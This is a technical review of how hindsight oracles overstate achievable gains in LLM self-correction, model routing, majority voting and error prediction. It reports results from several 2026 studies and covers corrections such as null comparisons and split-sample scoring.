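Samanta and colleagues report that their method with the oracle improves accuracy by 20 to 40% over ordinary reasoning. Part of that improvement comes from having the model write in steps, before any correction. On AIME, this change of format alone raised the accuracy of the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 24% to 65%. Correction then raised it to 70% with the oracle and 67% without. Averaged over the five sets, correction added 18.8 percentage points to step-by-step accuracy with the oracle and 1.0 without it, so the realistic method recovered about 5% of the oracle's gain.

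GPQA questions have four options, so a guesser who tried the remaining three in turn would reach 100% after three retries. The models reached only 66.4%, although questions that needed more than one correction went through 8.5 iterations on average across the oracle runs. The system does not show the model its earlier wrong answers, so the model can repeat them. The competition problems have no short list of options to try, so the oracle gain there is better evidence of correction. Even so, Samanta and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method corrects errors or succeeds by resampling in a structured way.

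The realistic version failed mainly at checking. A single self-check flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones, and the models broke more answers than they fixed. Requiring nine checks to agree cut false alarms to about 5%, but caught only 35% of the errors. Samanta and colleagues eventually got a small net gain by restoring the first answer if the system ran out of attempts, or if the model called an answer wrong but could not find a faulty step. The last column of the table includes this safeguard.

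### Hindsight and commitment

A router decides which of several language models should answer a question. Researchers often compare it with an oracle that counts a question as solved if any of the models got it right. The oracle has access to all the answers before it chooses, whereas a router must choose a model before that model has answered.

An oracle can be far more accurate than any real router when the models' answers vary at random. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. A router that commits to one model is right 10% of the time, whichever it chooses. The oracle's advantage of 55.1 percentage points comes entirely from having ten attempts and knowing which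 succeeded.

The 65.1% figure also holds only if the models succeed independently of one another. If all ten always succeed on the same occasions, the oracle scores only 10%, and if no two ever succeed together, it scores 100%. The oracle's score therefore can't be calculated from each model's accuracy alone.

Chen splits the gap between a router and this oracle into two parts:

oracle − router = (best commitment − router) + (oracle − best commitment).

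The best commitment is the score from always choosing the model most likely to answer each question correctly. A better router can reduce the gap between its own score and the best commitment, but not the gap between the best commitment and the oracle. Reducing that second gap requires calling several models and recognising the right answer afterwards. For 11 open models with 30 recorded responses per question, Chen estimated the second gap at 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond, assuming independence.

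*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) applies the same split to three newer models on MATH-500. The best single model, Nemotron Nano, was right 96.1% of the time. The best commitment scored 97.4%, and the hindsight oracle scored 98.0%. Calling Nano three times and accepting any right answer also scored 98.0%. So an oracle with three attempts from one model can match an oracle with three different models, even though a router has nothing to choose between when there is only one model.

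### How much of the gap routers recovered

Shihab and colleagues compared routers with the hindsight oracle on eight small open models. They used 200 to 300 items from each of four question sets, including HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description.

| Questions | Best single model | Oracle | Oracle gap (points) | Best router's gain (points) | Share recovered |
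|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

The best router's gains amount to three to eight questions per set. After allowing for the number of routers and models compared, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the best router was no better than the best single model. They did rule out a zero oracle gap on each of the four sets.

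These models gave the same answer each time, so randomness in their answers cannot explain the gap. But lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can still inflate it. If eight models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 90% of questions, while a single model would be right on about 25%. The models in the study do much better than random guessing, but on questions they cannot answer, an oracle still benefits when one of them happens to choose the right letter.

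Better router designs have not closed the gap with the oracle. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that many of them reach about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. On the RouterBench benchmark, the top 15 differ by only 0.23 percentage points. The paper attributes the shortfall to poor correctness prediction. Routers learn which models are strong in general, but not which one will be right on a particular question.

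Figures from LLMRouterBench, a comparison of routers that covers 33 models and 21 datasets, are consistent with this. Shihab and colleagues report that the best single model averages 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the oracle 91.6%. Using the best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight, gives 73.1%, so the best router does slightly worse than a rule that picks a model based only on which dataset a question comes from.

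### Headroom that comes from chance

Suppose two identical models each answer every question correctly half the time, and a researcher records one answer from each to every question. At least one model will be right on 75% of the questions, so if the researcher picks a correct model wherever there is one and scores the picks on the same answers, the result is 75%. If the models answered again, the same picks would be right 50% of the time, because neither model was better than the other on any question.

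Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured this effect in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five copies of a vision-language model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 responses from each copy to each of 240 test problems. They counted a problem as covered if a copy answered it correctly at least 10% of the time, meaning in at least 2 of its 16 responses. Choosing the best copy for each problem raised coverage by 11.3 percentage points over using the best single copy for every problem.

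To see how much of the observed gap could be due to chance, they pooled the 80 outcomes for each problem and split them at random into five groups of 16, as if the copies were equally good at that problem. Over 2,000 repetitions, the average gap was 0.096. Sampling noise alone could produce about 85% of the observed gap, and the remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

In another case, most of the headroom remained after the check. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) studied how many answers to sample before taking a majority vote. When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, sampling more answers makes the vote more likely to return it. On GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 answers instead of one lowered accuracy on 57% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B, although average accuracy rose slightly.

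An oracle that picked the best number of answers for each question, from 1 to 64, scored 14 points higher than a single answer for Qwen and 17 points higher for Llama. But Bahuguna used the same answers to choose the number and to score the result. A separate check suggested that this overstated the gain by 4 to 5 points, so the real gain is probably 10 to 14 points. Realistic rules still recovered almost none of the gain that voting alone missed. A rule that stopped early when the first eight answers mostly agreed scored 36.8% for Qwen, while always voting over 64 answers scored 36.9%.

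### Getting a fairer estimate

The simplest remedy is to record more responses per question, which brings each estimated success rate closer to the true one. When Cakiroglu and colleagues collected 64 new responses from each copy instead of 16, the observed gap fell from 0.113 to 0.058. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks, shows that the bias in oracle estimates shrinks as a power of the number of responses per question, and offers ways to correct for the remaining bias. With only one response per model, the oracle's score depends heavily on which response was recorded. In Chen's test of three newer models, oracles built from single responses ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, a wider range than the 0.6-point gap between the oracle and the best commitment.

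Another remedy is to choose using one set of responses and score using another. Cakiroglu and colleagues picked the best copy of each problem using eight of its responses and scored it on the other eight. The gap fell to 0.020. Splitting the responses prevents chance variation in the ones used for choosing from inflating the score, but it leaves fewer responses for each step, so the choices are worse and the scores noisier.

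A null comparison, such as randomly reassigning each question's outcomes among the models, shows how large a gap to expect if the models do not differ. It requires several responses per model to each question. With only one response per model, reassigning them leaves the oracle's score unchanged, because every question still has the same number of right answers.

A null comparison can also miss real differences. In simulations with a true gap of about 0.05, the test used by Cakiroglu and colleagues detected the gap only half the time with 16 responses per copy, and 90% of the time with 64. In their simulations with 16 responses, subtracting the null average from the observed gap gave only 14% to 35% of the true gap when that gap was at least 0.02.

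### Screening with an oracle

Oracle tests are still useful because they can show, with little effort, that an approach isn't worth pursuing. In Chen's test of three newer models, even perfect knowledge of each model's chance of success would have added only about 1.3 points over always calling Nano. That estimate uses the same responses for choosing and scoring, so it is more likely to be too high than too low. A team with these models and similar questions has little reason to build a router to improve accuracy, though it might still want one to save money.

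An oracle can also show which part of a system limits its performance. Samanta and colleagues used the answer key to check answers, so they could study the other steps separately. Larger models found the first faulty step fairly reliably, and a retry was two to four times as likely to succeed if the reasoning the system kept contained no errors. These results suggest that checking is the step to improve.

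Cakiroglu and colleagues use the oracle gap to work out how accurate a router must be. In their main test, the choice of copy mattered on 23.3% of problems, where some copies passed the 10% mark and others did not. To beat the best single copy, a router has to choose a passing copy on more than 51.8% of those problems. Three simple routers that read the problem text chose one on 48% to 59% of them, and none had a statistically clear gain.

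A failed method does not show that the ceiling is out of reach because, as Shihab and colleagues point out, poor results reflect the limits of the routers tested, not of the information in the question. Cakiroglu and colleagues also built an artificial case in which a visible feature of each problem determined which copy was best, and a router recovered 0.079 of a 0.146 gap. When they trained copies more heavily on different datasets, genuine specialists appeared, and some routers seemed to benefit when the standard was a 70% success rate, but not when it was 10%.

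Self-correction has improved too. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to revise their answers without an answer key in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula true. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check.

| Model | SAT: first answer | SAT: revised | Expert exam: first answer | Expert exam: revised |
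|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

The expert exam is the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, and the Gemini Pro row uses version 3 for SAT and 2.5 for the exam. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of SAT problems and on 6% to 9% of exam questions. Despite the GPT-4 results, models can correct themselves without an answer key, at least on problems whose answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the extra computing time, such as voting over several new answers, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself.

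### What carries over to error prediction

The equivalent of the guessing comparison in error prediction is to give a very simple rule the same oracle label. On the dental exam, the rule could reject every answer for which most explanations contained a hallucination, without using training or metadata. If it matched the trained predictor's 88 correct verdicts, the metadata and training would have added nothing to the upper bound.

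Researchers can also build a null comparison by shuffling the hallucination labels among the questions, retraining the predictor, and repeating this many times. The results show how much accuracy five inputs can appear to add by luck on 98 questions. This test cannot detect whether the judge saw the answer key, because shuffling removes any link between the inputs and the labels, including one created by a leak.

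The highest of the eight oracle scores on the dental exam is probably partly due to luck, because it was chosen and scored on the same questions. A team that wants to quote it should measure it again on new ones.

Hindsight matters mainly for predictors that see only the question, such as the probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained. Researchers need several answers per question to estimate how well such a predictor could do.

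Counting a question as correct when any answer is right applies only to systems with several attempts. A correctness predictor that accepts or rejects a single answer cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. But if the system can call another model after each rejection, it can score higher than any router could. In the example of ten models with a 10% chance each, a system with a perfect predictor could check answers one at a time, stop at the first right one, and reach the full 65.1% with an average of about 6.5 calls per question.

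That score is very sensitive to missed errors, because the system has up to ten chances to accept a wrong answer. Suppose the predictor accepts every right answer and has an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong one. At each step, the system stops with a right answer 10% of the time, stops with a wrong one 18% of the time and otherwise continues. Over ten models, it returns a right answer on 34% of questions and a wrong one on 62%.
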